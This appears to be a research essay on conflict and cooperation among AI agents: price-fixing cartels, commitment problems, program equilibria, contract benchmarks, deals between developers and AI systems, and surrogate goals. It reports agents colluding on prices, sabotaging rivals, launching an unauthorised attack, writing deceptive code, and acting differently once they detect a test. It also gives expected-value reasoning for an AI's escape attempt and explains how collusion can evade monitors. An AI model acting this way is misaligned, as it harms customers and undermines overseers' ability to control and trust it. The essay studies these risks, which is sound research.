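A price cartel is a kind of truce. The agents stop undercutting one another and each does better than it would in a price war, but their customers pay higher prices. The abilities the agents used to end the fight over the backend, such as recognising a shared interest and proposing a rule that everyone can accept, are also useful for fixing prices.

Anthropic saw this in a separate experiment with a simple pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and sold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny after Anthropic removed all direct communication, by watching a public list.

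In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, argues that training agents to work together can make them too ready to adopt a group's goals, while training them to compete can make them exploitative and prone to conflict. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson cites OpenAI's view that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents.

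Anthropic gave Claude training that was meant to make it resist other agents, but the model that received it also formed cartels with them. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training, but Andon Labs still found price-fixing in Opus 4.8. Competitive training can therefore encourage both conflict and collusion, because an agent that wants profit will fight or cooperate depending on which pays better. None of these studies trained a model to avoid conflict and then measured whether it colluded more, so they show that the danger is plausible but not how large it is.

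Monitoring may not prevent collusion either. Anderson warns that if collusion earns high rewards, adding a model to watch for it will push agents to collude more subtly. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical schemes, it seemed worried about punishment rather than right and wrong. A monitor that only reads messages would also miss the agents that matched prices without sending any.

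### Setting up a more informative test

None of the agents in the backend experiment knew about the others at the start, so the results can't show how much of the fighting an early explanation would have prevented. Researchers could find out by changing one condition at a time.

| Change to the test | Likely cause of the fighting if the change reduces it |
|---|---|
| Tell each agent what orders the others have | Ignorance of the others' orders |
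| Give the agents a place to exchange messages | Lack of a way to explain themselves or bargain |
| Let them make an agreement that software enforces | Fear that others will break their promises |
| Tell each agent which second-best results its principal would accept | Goals that leave no room for compromise |

Some of these changes work only together. For example, agents that can't talk will struggle to use a system for binding agreements. Testing every combination of the first three changes takes eight versions of the experiment, or 960 runs for each model at 120 runs per version. If around half of the runs end in fighting, a comparison of two versions has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 18 percentage points in how often they do, but it would often miss smaller differences.

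Communication channels can matter even when agents are not in conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A test of this kind would show whether a message board was enough to prevent this or whether the agents also needed an enforced quota.

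Results also depend on which models are paired. In the most competitive games that Yao and colleagues ran, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the highest possible joint score, compared with 63.7 per cent for pairs of Sonnet copies and 68.2 per cent for pairs of GPT-5 mini copies. Judging a model only by how it treats its own copies can therefore mislead, though the advantage of mixed pairs mostly disappeared in games with less conflict.

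Researchers should record the damage, how long it lasted and whose instructions the agents abandoned, as well as how the run ended, because a late truce can do more harm than a quick defeat. Suppose that three principals each value a backend in their own language at 100 and each lose 10 for every hour the backend is down. If one agent locks out the others after half an hour, one principal gains 100 and the three lose 15 between them, for a total of 85. If the agents sabotage one another for three hours before agreeing to settle the matter with a tournament, the total is only 10. A fair draw at the start would have produced 100.

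Tests should also count losses to people outside the agreement. A score based only on the sellers' profits would treat a cartel as a success. In the July Arena runs, according to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid its customers just $8.54 in refunds over six simulated years. Project Deal's interviews recorded the prices people wanted, so a similar study could also count the sales that the buyer and seller would both have welcomed but their agents failed to make.

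As with the simulated nuclear crises, the results may mislead if agents can tell a test from real use. The agents in Vending-Bench often realised that they were in a simulation and sometimes used this to justify colluding. In the backend experiment, by contrast, a copy of Mythos Preview worried that locking out the other agents could harm real colleagues, but considered doing it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could tell real records of AI use from artificial copies of the same tasks 79 per cent of the time.

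Test results also depend on whether anyone can step in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents under a single organisation, agents that share rules across several organisations, and agents on open networks with no central authority. The three agents in Anthropic's experiment worked on machines that one organisation controlled, so it made sense to ask a human to decide. On an open network, there may be nobody with authority over all the agents, so researchers should include runs in which the agents ask for help and no one answers.

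## Making agreements that AI systems can verify and keep

In the two-day example, A attacked because B could not bind itself to keep paying once it had become stronger. Clifton and colleagues describe two ways very capable AI systems might avoid this problem. Each agent could copy itself and let the other inspect the copy until the other was satisfied that it knew what the agent had committed to. Or the agents could build a successor, a new AI system whose goal is to follow their treaty.

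### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have a precise model of mutual inspection. Suppose A and B can each leave the other's servers alone (cooperate) or sabotage them (defect). The table shows A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets one unit more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

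In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of such games in which each side submits a program that reads the other side's program and then makes the choice. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of this program are an example:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
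else:
    defect
```

The two copies cooperate, and each side gets 2. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets 0 at best, so A has no reason to switch. A also can't change its mind after B cooperates, because A's program makes the choice.

The arrangement is stable but brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the program will defect against a version of itself that differs only by an irrelevant comment in the code. If two developers implemented the same idea with slightly different code, their programs would defect against each other. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), more ambitious ways of analysing code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

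*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that searches for a proof instead of comparing the text of the two programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It can cooperate with a program whose code is quite different from its own, but never with one that defects.

When such a program meets a copy of itself, the reasoning looks circular, since each has to prove that the other will find a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both copies cooperate" had a proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the proof exists, so the copies find it and cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and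 Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that this also works for programs that give up after a limited search, as long as the limit is high enough, but that running such a search is computationally impractical.

A program can also simulate its partner. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates outright. Each level above then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. With three players, each simulation has to run two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

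These programs sometimes defect against programs that are open to cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate will exploit one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. The two programs follow the same rule with cooperation and defection swapped, so they must choose opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

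Agents also can't determine which agreement to make just by reading each other's code. If A's program is written to accept no fewer than 65 of the 100 units of computing capacity and B's is written to give A no more than 60, their commitments are incompatible.

### What neural networks would have to reveal

None of this applies to neural networks unless A knows that the network it inspected is the one that will act. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes chips that run software in an isolated area and produce cryptographic proof of which software is running. B could use one to prove which model it ran without handing over the model. Running software this way on recent Nvidia chips reduces performance by at most about 7 per cent. But researchers have broken into such isolated areas, for example by studying the timing of memory access, and a hostile government might be able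 to do the same.

A would also have to work out what the network will do. Even if B ran the same model as A, A would need to see B's instructions and memory. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment were copies of one model and still sabotaged one another because they had different instructions. If B ran a different model, A would have to predict its behaviour from its parameters, which nobody can yet do reliably.

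A could test B instead, but if B could tell a test from the real interaction, it could cooperate in every test and defect when it mattered. A would then be in the situation Duclaux and colleagues study, where players can always change what their program does without changing what the other side observes. The researchers prove that, for programs that don't choose at random, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither side could observe anything, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect.

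Finally, B must be unable to retrain the network after the inspection, or to act through another system that A has not seen.

AI agents could avoid some of these difficulties by writing short programs to make their decisions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

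Whether that is accurate enough depends on the stakes. Suppose B cooperates when it judges that A's program will cooperate, and is right 88 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in the table, a cooperative program is worth 1.64 to A on average and a program that defects is worth 0.36, so A cooperates. If A would lose 100 instead of 1 when it cooperated and B didn't, the cooperative program would be worth about −10. A would then defect unless B's accuracy was above 98 per cent.

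Newer models are probably better at reading code, but probably also at writing deceptive code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for repeated games, agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. This gave them no large advantage over their opponents, though the games were simple and nothing real was at stake. A short program also binds an agent only in the decisions the program controls. For example, a program that manages access to a shared server couldn't stop the agent from attacking the server by another route.

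### Why capable systems might still fail

Clifton and colleagues doubt that such solutions would always be ready in time. In the two-day example, B would have to finish building a trustworthy successor before A decided to attack.

Verification may also use up more than it saves. In that example, A and B would lose a total of 20 units by fighting. If proving that B would keep its promise used up more than 20 units, including anything they lost to other rivals in the meantime, they would do better to fight.

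Some agents may also want conflict, or mind it too little. Besides spiteful agents, Clifton and colleagues describe agents that would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except their favourite. Two such agents with different favourites would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, without choosing to. Clifton and colleagues think such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions still narrow the bargaining range. Training could produce these preferences by accident. If developers always keep whichever of two agents scores higher, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by giving up 5 points to make its rival lose 10.

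A little evidence suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't lead to cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily when they played only once. Theory predicts this when promises aren't binding, so the result suggests that capable agents need a commitment device at least as much as weaker ones do. It doesn't show that they would fail to build one if they had the chance.

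### Loyal agents and unwanted conflicts

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that AI systems can end up in ruinous conflicts their principals would reject, even if they sincerely try to do what their principals want. This can happen when a system lacks the means to avoid the conflict or misunderstands what its principal would accept. Asking the principal would often prevent this, but not always.

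Suppose a firm could spend 5 units to make its agent easy for rivals to inspect, but it saves the money and releases the agent sooner. A year later, a rival doesn't trust the agent's promises, and the two firms fight, which costs the first firm 10 units. By then, the agent may be right that fighting is its best option, and the firm may agree. The firm's mistake was building an agent that could not prove it would keep its promises.

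An agent may also have to respond to a threat within seconds, while its principal is asleep or unreachable. Or it may consult its principal, but only after months of its own advice have changed what the principal considers a fair settlement.

One objection is that people could leave these problems to loyal AI assistants, which may soon do such research much faster. Clifton and colleagues agree that people should put off any question that can wait. I find their argument for starting now convincing for choices that are hard to reverse, such as how to design the first systems that bargain on behalf of governments. It is weaker for bargaining theory in general, which assistants could work out later.

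They also think it may be possible to make an AI system less prone to conflict even if it doesn't end up with the goals its developers intended. For example, developers may still be able to avoid training that rewards the system for harming others.

### Contracts between language models

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether enforceable contracts help current models cooperate. In their game, CT-Bench, a red player and a blue player each try to cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square. Each player starts with chips of its own colour and two green chips for the green corner squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the opposite corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't get there.

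The researchers used 80 boards. On 20, each player could reach the goal alone, and on another 20, each needed two of the other's chips. On the remaining 40, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player needed help. In the main version, players promised to supply chips for each other's later moves and could break these promises. This creates a commitment problem, because a player that has already received help may have no reason to give any in return.

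Before the game started, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- In a coded square contract, they agreed who would pay for which squares. Software then made the payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero.
- A plain-language square contract covered the same kind of agreement, but a separate model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it.
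- In a coded points contract, a player promised to hand over up to 20 points if it reached the goal.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models.

| Average over the six models | No contract | Coded squares | Plain-language squares | Coded points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest possible joint score | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
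| Games in which both players reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Informal promises that players failed to keep | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |
| Unequal boards on which both players beat what they could have scored alone | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% |

Only the coded square contract made a large difference. Players that had one also made 38 per cent fewer informal promises, presumably because they needed them less.

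The gains came almost entirely from the three models that had done worst without contracts. The share of games in which both players reached the goal rose from 43 to 76 per cent for GPT-4.1, from 44 to 80 per cent for the larger Qwen model and from 26 to 68 per cent for the smaller one. The share hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout, although that model had failed to keep 53 per cent of its promises, compared with only 23 per cent for GPT-4.1. So the contracts may have helped partly by making the models plan a route together before they moved.

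Another comparison suggests that binding promises also mattered. When players swapped chips on the spot and so had no promises to break, the same contract raised the share of successful games by only 6 percentage points, compared with 19 in the main version. A version in which players negotiated the same plan without enforcement would better separate the effect of enforcing a plan from the effect of negotiating one.

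Plain-language contracts lowered the success rate on boards where each player needed the other. Both players reached the goal in 46 per cent of those games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. The model that interpreted the contracts made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its mistakes don't explain the result. Neither kind of contract covered quite enough squares on average, so the players still needed to trade. But players with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason.

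On the unequal boards, the coded square contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A firm whose agent was in the stronger position would therefore have had little reason to sign. In points contracts, the stronger GPT-4.1 player secured a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position, and 5.1 when neither could.

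These results are encouraging evidence that models can write useful contracts, but we can't conclude much from them about preventing war. Enforcement in CT-Bench takes no resources, and neither player can become strong enough to resist it. All the models tested were also well behind the current best ones, and none played against a different model.

### Enforcement from outside

If agents can't bind themselves, a third party may be able to enforce their agreement. In the two-day example, a peaceful split required B to hand over everything on the first day and 40 units on the second. B would keep 60 units on the second day but could expect 80 from fighting. An enforcer therefore has to be able to take more than 20 units from B after B has become stronger. If the enforcer would succeed only half the time, it has to threaten B with a loss of more than 40.

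B could instead deposit other assets with a third party while it was still weak, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. This works only if the deposit is large enough and B can't seize it back.

Courts can enforce an agreement between two firms, and rival governments might accept a guarantor, as the parties did in some of the civil wars that Walter studied. Any enforcer also has to find out what the AI agents agreed and whether they kept to it. Wyse and colleagues see helping with this as the main use of a written contract.

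Schlegel and Sun note that contracts rarely cover every situation and are expensive to enforce. They also warn that whoever runs an agreement may exploit what it learns. For example, a cloud company that enforced agreements between AI agents on its servers could favour its own products. Secure hardware reduces the need for trust, but the agents still have to trust its manufacturer.

### Deals between people and AI systems

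Some researchers want people to make agreements with AI systems that have goals of their own. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes what each side could offer. People could offer money, or computing time for the system to use as it liked. In return, the system could work honestly, admit that it had tampered with safety tests, or report other copies of itself that misbehaved.

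The case for rewarding an AI system for not trying to escape its developer's control is the same as the case for peace between A and B. Suppose the system thinks an escape attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and values success at 100 and failure at 0. The attempt is worth 10, so the system should prefer any reward worth more than 10. But if it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the developer will deliver the reward, the reward has to be worth more than 20.

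The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI systems should have some rights to own property and make contracts, as corporations do. A court could then order a developer to pay what it owed an AI system under a contract. Salib says an AI system with no cooperative way to pursue its goals has only uncooperative ones. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks these rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly necessary.

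Lack of trust is a serious obstacle. Researchers often put AI systems in invented situations to see whether they will misbehave, so a system has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Pan points out that developers have a particularly strong incentive to trick a system into revealing goals they did not intend. A developer could promise never to lie about deals, but it would have to keep that promise even when a lie would make a useful experiment.

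It is also unclear who would be making the deal. A promise by one copy of a model may not bind the other copies, and a developer may replace the model before payment is due. No one knows what AI systems want, or whether they want anything. Pan responds that a deal can work as long as the system's behaviour responds to the offer, whether or not it has any experiences.

There is little evidence so far. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether a deal would stop Claude 3 Opus from lying to experimenters. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and they made the donation. According to Transformer, however, the money does not seem to have been the deciding factor. Claude 3 Opus also had no realistic alternative to the deal, so the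 result is weak evidence of how a system with a real chance of escape would respond.

At first, the developer could break its side of an agreement and the AI system could do little about it. If AI systems later became stronger than the courts, people would have no way to enforce the systems' side. The safest deals are therefore small exchanges that both sides can complete and check immediately. For example, an AI system could show where it had hidden a flaw in some code in return for computing time that same day. A promise never to seize power would matter more, but people might not find out that a system had broken it until it was too late.

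### Matching remedies to causes

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible, so a remedy for one cause of bargaining failure can make another worse. In the earlier threat game, if A can bind itself and B refuses 60 per cent of the time, A and B together lose an average of 7.2 units per threat. Anyone who introduces such a device should therefore watch for signs that it isn't working.

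| Cause of failure | Device that addresses it | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength or resolve | Proof of the relevant facts, including conditional disclosure | Agents refuse inspection, or still disagree about the odds after seeing the same evidence |
| A coming shift in power | Payments in stages, deposits, outside enforcement, or code that the other side can verify | The rising side delays payments as it grows stronger, or retrains its agent after an inspection |
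| An advantage from striking first | Backups that the rival can't reach | Agents still prepare to attack at the first alarm |
| A stake that doesn't divide | An enforced draw, or taking turns | The loser disputes the result or keeps preparing to fight |
| Incompatible commitments | A delay before demands become binding, or demands that adjust to the other side's | Agents commit earlier, or bind themselves secretly during the delay |
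| Threats | A policy of refusal, or surrogate goals that draw threats away from what the principal cares about | Threats are as common as before, and agents carry out more of them |
| A preference for conflict | Training that does not reward harming rivals | An agent turns down enforceable offers that are worth more to its principal than fighting |
| A loyal agent that misjudges its principal | A duty to consult before any step that is hard to reverse | The principal learns of commitments only after the agent has made them |

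## Reducing the harm done when a threat is carried out

Most of the remedies described so far work by preventing fights and threats. A principal can also reduce the damage when prevention fails by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). His example is a person who wants above all to stay alive, and who makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

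### Advertisements and burnt money

Suppose an AI agent manages a firm's business in a local market. A rival demands that the firm leave, which would cost the firm $120 and bring the rival $120. The rival threatens that if the agent refuses, it will spend $100 on negative advertisements that cost the firm $300. The agent refuses 30 per cent of such threats, and the rival always carries out the threat when refused. Per threat, the firm loses an average of $90 to advertisements (0.3 × $300) and $84 by giving in (0.7 × $120).

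The firm now changes the agent so that it treats the rival burning $100 and the rival spending $100 on advertisements as equally bad. If the rival threatens to burn the money, the agent still gives in 70 per cent of the time, and the rival still expects 0.7 × 120 − 0.3 × 100 = $54 from each threat. But when the agent refuses, the rival burns its own money and the firm loses nothing. The firm's average loss from executed threats falls from $90 to zero, and its total loss falls from $174 to $84.

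The remaining $84 is what the agent loses by giving in. A surrogate goal doesn't reduce that loss, so the rival has no reason to object. A policy of never giving in, however, would cost the rival $54 per threat, and Baumann worries that threateners would punish agents for adopting such policies. They would target the original goal, because that is what the agent cares about when it chooses the policy. He therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and adding tougher policies later.

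### What has to hold

The rival's position stays the same only if both threats cost it the same amount. If the advertisements would also bring the rival $40 in new sales, their net cost is $60, and it would rather run them than burn $100. The firm would then have to make its agent treat the burning of $60 as equivalent to the advertisements, but it may not know that figure. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles. Costs also change over time (better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, for example), so Baumann recommends a surrogate whose cost to the threatener rises and falls with that of the original threat.

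The agent must also respond to both threats in the same way. Suppose it refuses 33 per cent of threats to burn money but still refuses 30 per cent of threats to advertise. Threatening to burn money is now worth 0.67 × 120 − 0.33 × 100 = $47.40 to the rival, while threatening to advertise is still worth $54. That difference of three percentage points in refusal rates is enough to make the rival go back to threatening to advertise. Refusing only 27 per cent of threats to burn money would be a less serious error, because the rival would switch to those threats, but the firm would give in more often.

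Finally, the rival has to believe that the agent cares about the burnt money. Otherwise the rival will threaten to advertise, and the surrogate goal won't protect the firm. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of it can use it for extortion. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it into an AI system from the start. Clifton suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving one fact without revealing others. This could prove that the agent has the surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat.

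Even if all three conditions hold exactly, the rival has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. If it tossed a coin, the firm's average loss from executed threats would fall only to $45. Clifton proposes making the surrogate slightly cheaper to threaten. The firm's agent might treat a threat to burn $95 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, which would save the rival an average of $1.50 per threat.

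The firm could instead make its agent a little more likely to refuse threats to advertise. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) warn that a rival might ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence, and the firm would then have changed how its agent responds to real threats. If the agent refused 35 per cent of them, the average damage from such a rival's advertisements would rise from $90 to $105.

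A spiteful rival would ignore the surrogate goal on purpose, because it wants to hurt the firm and burning money doesn't do that. A rival that wants to apply as much pressure as possible might threaten both to burn money and to run the advertisements. For the second problem, Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that the rival can add pressure by threatening to burn more money instead of adding advertisements.

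Threats against groups are harder to redirect. Suppose ten firms depend on one data centre and each gives its agent a different surrogate goal. An extortionist can pressure all ten with one threat against the data centre, but would need ten separate threats to pressure them through their surrogate goals. The firms could agree on a shared surrogate goal, but then each might have to respond to threats that would otherwise have concerned only the others.

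### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can meet the second condition, an equal response. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In each, someone makes a demand and backs it with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn an equal amount of money, or a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model can only give in or refuse.

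The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught a model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered the ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure had the model check for a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
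- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step procedure uses separate conversations to address the most damaging error in the advertising example. A model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may refuse more often because its user is in no real danger. With separate conversations, the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat.

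For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. For each method, they squared the difference between the rate for surrogate threats and the original rate for ordinary threats, then averaged the squares over the scenarios. They also corrected for the error from using only 20 samples. On this scale, a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

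The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it. In such situations, an agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might waste its principal's resources, for instance by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in decisions when burning money was not a threat |
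|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10 if it did not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps, with or without the fine-tuned rewriter | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt did worse on ordinary threats. It also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of these tests, mainly because the model more often refused to answer, but did not have this effect on GPT-4.

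The three-step procedure therefore seems the best choice overall, although it failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The average squared error also doesn't show whether an agent refuses surrogate threats too often or too rarely, which a firm would need to know.

The models were long out of date when the study appeared in April 2026. The researchers had used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned two years earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in recognising and rewriting threats, and they might also be better at noticing that a rewritten threat was artificial.

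The models' ordinary behaviour needed a lot of guidance too. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers added detailed instructions about which threats deserved a concession, so the study compares surrogate threats with a partly artificial standard. The study also had no threatener who could choose between threats. It gives fairly good evidence that developers can make a model respond to two threats in nearly the same way, but it doesn't test whether a rival would believe this or switch to the harmless threat.

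### Keeping the new goal in its place

One way to stop an agent from pursuing its surrogate goal in ordinary life is to base the goal on something that hardly ever happens. Platinum spheres of an exact size are rarer than burning money, so they work better. Baumann prefers a dormant goal, which matters to the agent only when somebody makes a threat. But the agent then has to tell threats from offers of trade, which he considers quite difficult. For example, "Pay me or I will stop supplying you" could be either.

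Dormancy matters even more for Baumann's most ambitious variant, in which carrying out the surrogate threat would do good. The firm could make its agent averse to the rival giving $100 to a charity the firm supports. Carrying out the threat would then benefit the charity, but an agent whose aversion was always active would try to prevent such gifts. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle.

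Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, raises another objection. Once an agent truly cares about burnt money, it has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate, then a third. Clifton adds that each new surrogate must be more attractive to threaten than the last. If each were 5 per cent cheaper, the tenth would cost the rival only about $60, and the agent might give away far more than it would with a single surrogate.

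Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping its modified goals, or that it could leave its goals unchanged and take surrogate threats seriously as a policy, because it sees that this policy serves its goals best. Both answers seem reasonable in principle, but the second works only for an agent that sticks to a policy even when doing so no longer helps in the case at hand.

### Improvements that need no forecast

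Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines precisely. (A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off.) Suppose that several principals leave a game *G* to their representatives, who will reach some outcome *P*(*G*) that the principals may be unable to predict. The principals could instead tell the representatives to play another game, *H*, which rules out some of the options and gives the representatives different payoffs to pursue. *H* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if every principal is certain to find *P*(*H*) at least as good as *P*(*G*), judged by the principals' original payoffs. It is strict if at least one principal might also do better.

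In the main example, two countries want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives country A's payoff first.

| | B: army, demands | B: army, refrains | B: no army, demands | B: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| A: army, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
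| A: no army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| A: no army, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A and B each do better with an army, whatever the other does, so both will arm. That leaves the four outcomes in the upper left corner. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each.

The two governments could tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat both sides making demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives would then face the same payoffs as before for each of the four outcomes, so they would have every reason to make the same choices, even though the real consequences would differ.

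| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and both gain 4 if there would have been a war. If the probability of war was *w*, each country gains 4*w* on average. The governments can see that they should agree without knowing *w*. They need to assume only that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way.

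An ordinary compromise is much harder to reach. Suppose each government thinks its own representative has a 90 per cent chance of getting the desert and a 10 per cent chance of ending up at war. Each then expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, which makes 3 in total. No outcome is worth more than 2 to the two countries together, so they can't agree on a fixed one. But each expects 1.9 under the new instructions, so both accept them without settling whose estimate is right.

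The representatives must treat a double demand as a disaster. If they knew it was harmless and acted on that knowledge, demanding would always be the better choice and both would do it. Each country would then get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2. Each government must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone could lose 5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rest on commitments others can verify afterwards.

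A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement in which only one side has to change its agent. Another kind keeps the original bargaining and changes only what follows if it fails. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this renegotiation. In the dispute over 100 units of computing capacity, A and B could make the demands they would have made anyway. If those demands were incompatible, the agents would settle the dispute with a simulated fight, like the countries that trusted a war simulator.

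In a research agenda on these agreements, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent. Two armies that let their champions fight in their place still settled the dispute by combat but avoided most of the deaths, provided that the losing army went home.

### Selling the damage

Not every game has an improvement of this kind. In plain Chicken, neither driver has an option that is always worse, so there is nothing to rule out. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that payments can help in some of these games.

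One of their methods brings in an outside investor. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, and every other outcome is worth a combined 6. The drivers write down their choices and reveal them simultaneously. If both have written "dare", they take a peaceful outcome worth 6 instead of crashing, but pay the investor 24. This leaves each of them with −9, so they have the same reason to avoid daring as before. If the investor thinks each driver will dare one time in six, it expects both to dare one time in 36, which makes the expected payment 24 ÷ 36, or two-thirds of a unit. The investor may pay the drivers up to that much in advance, and they keep the money whatever happens.

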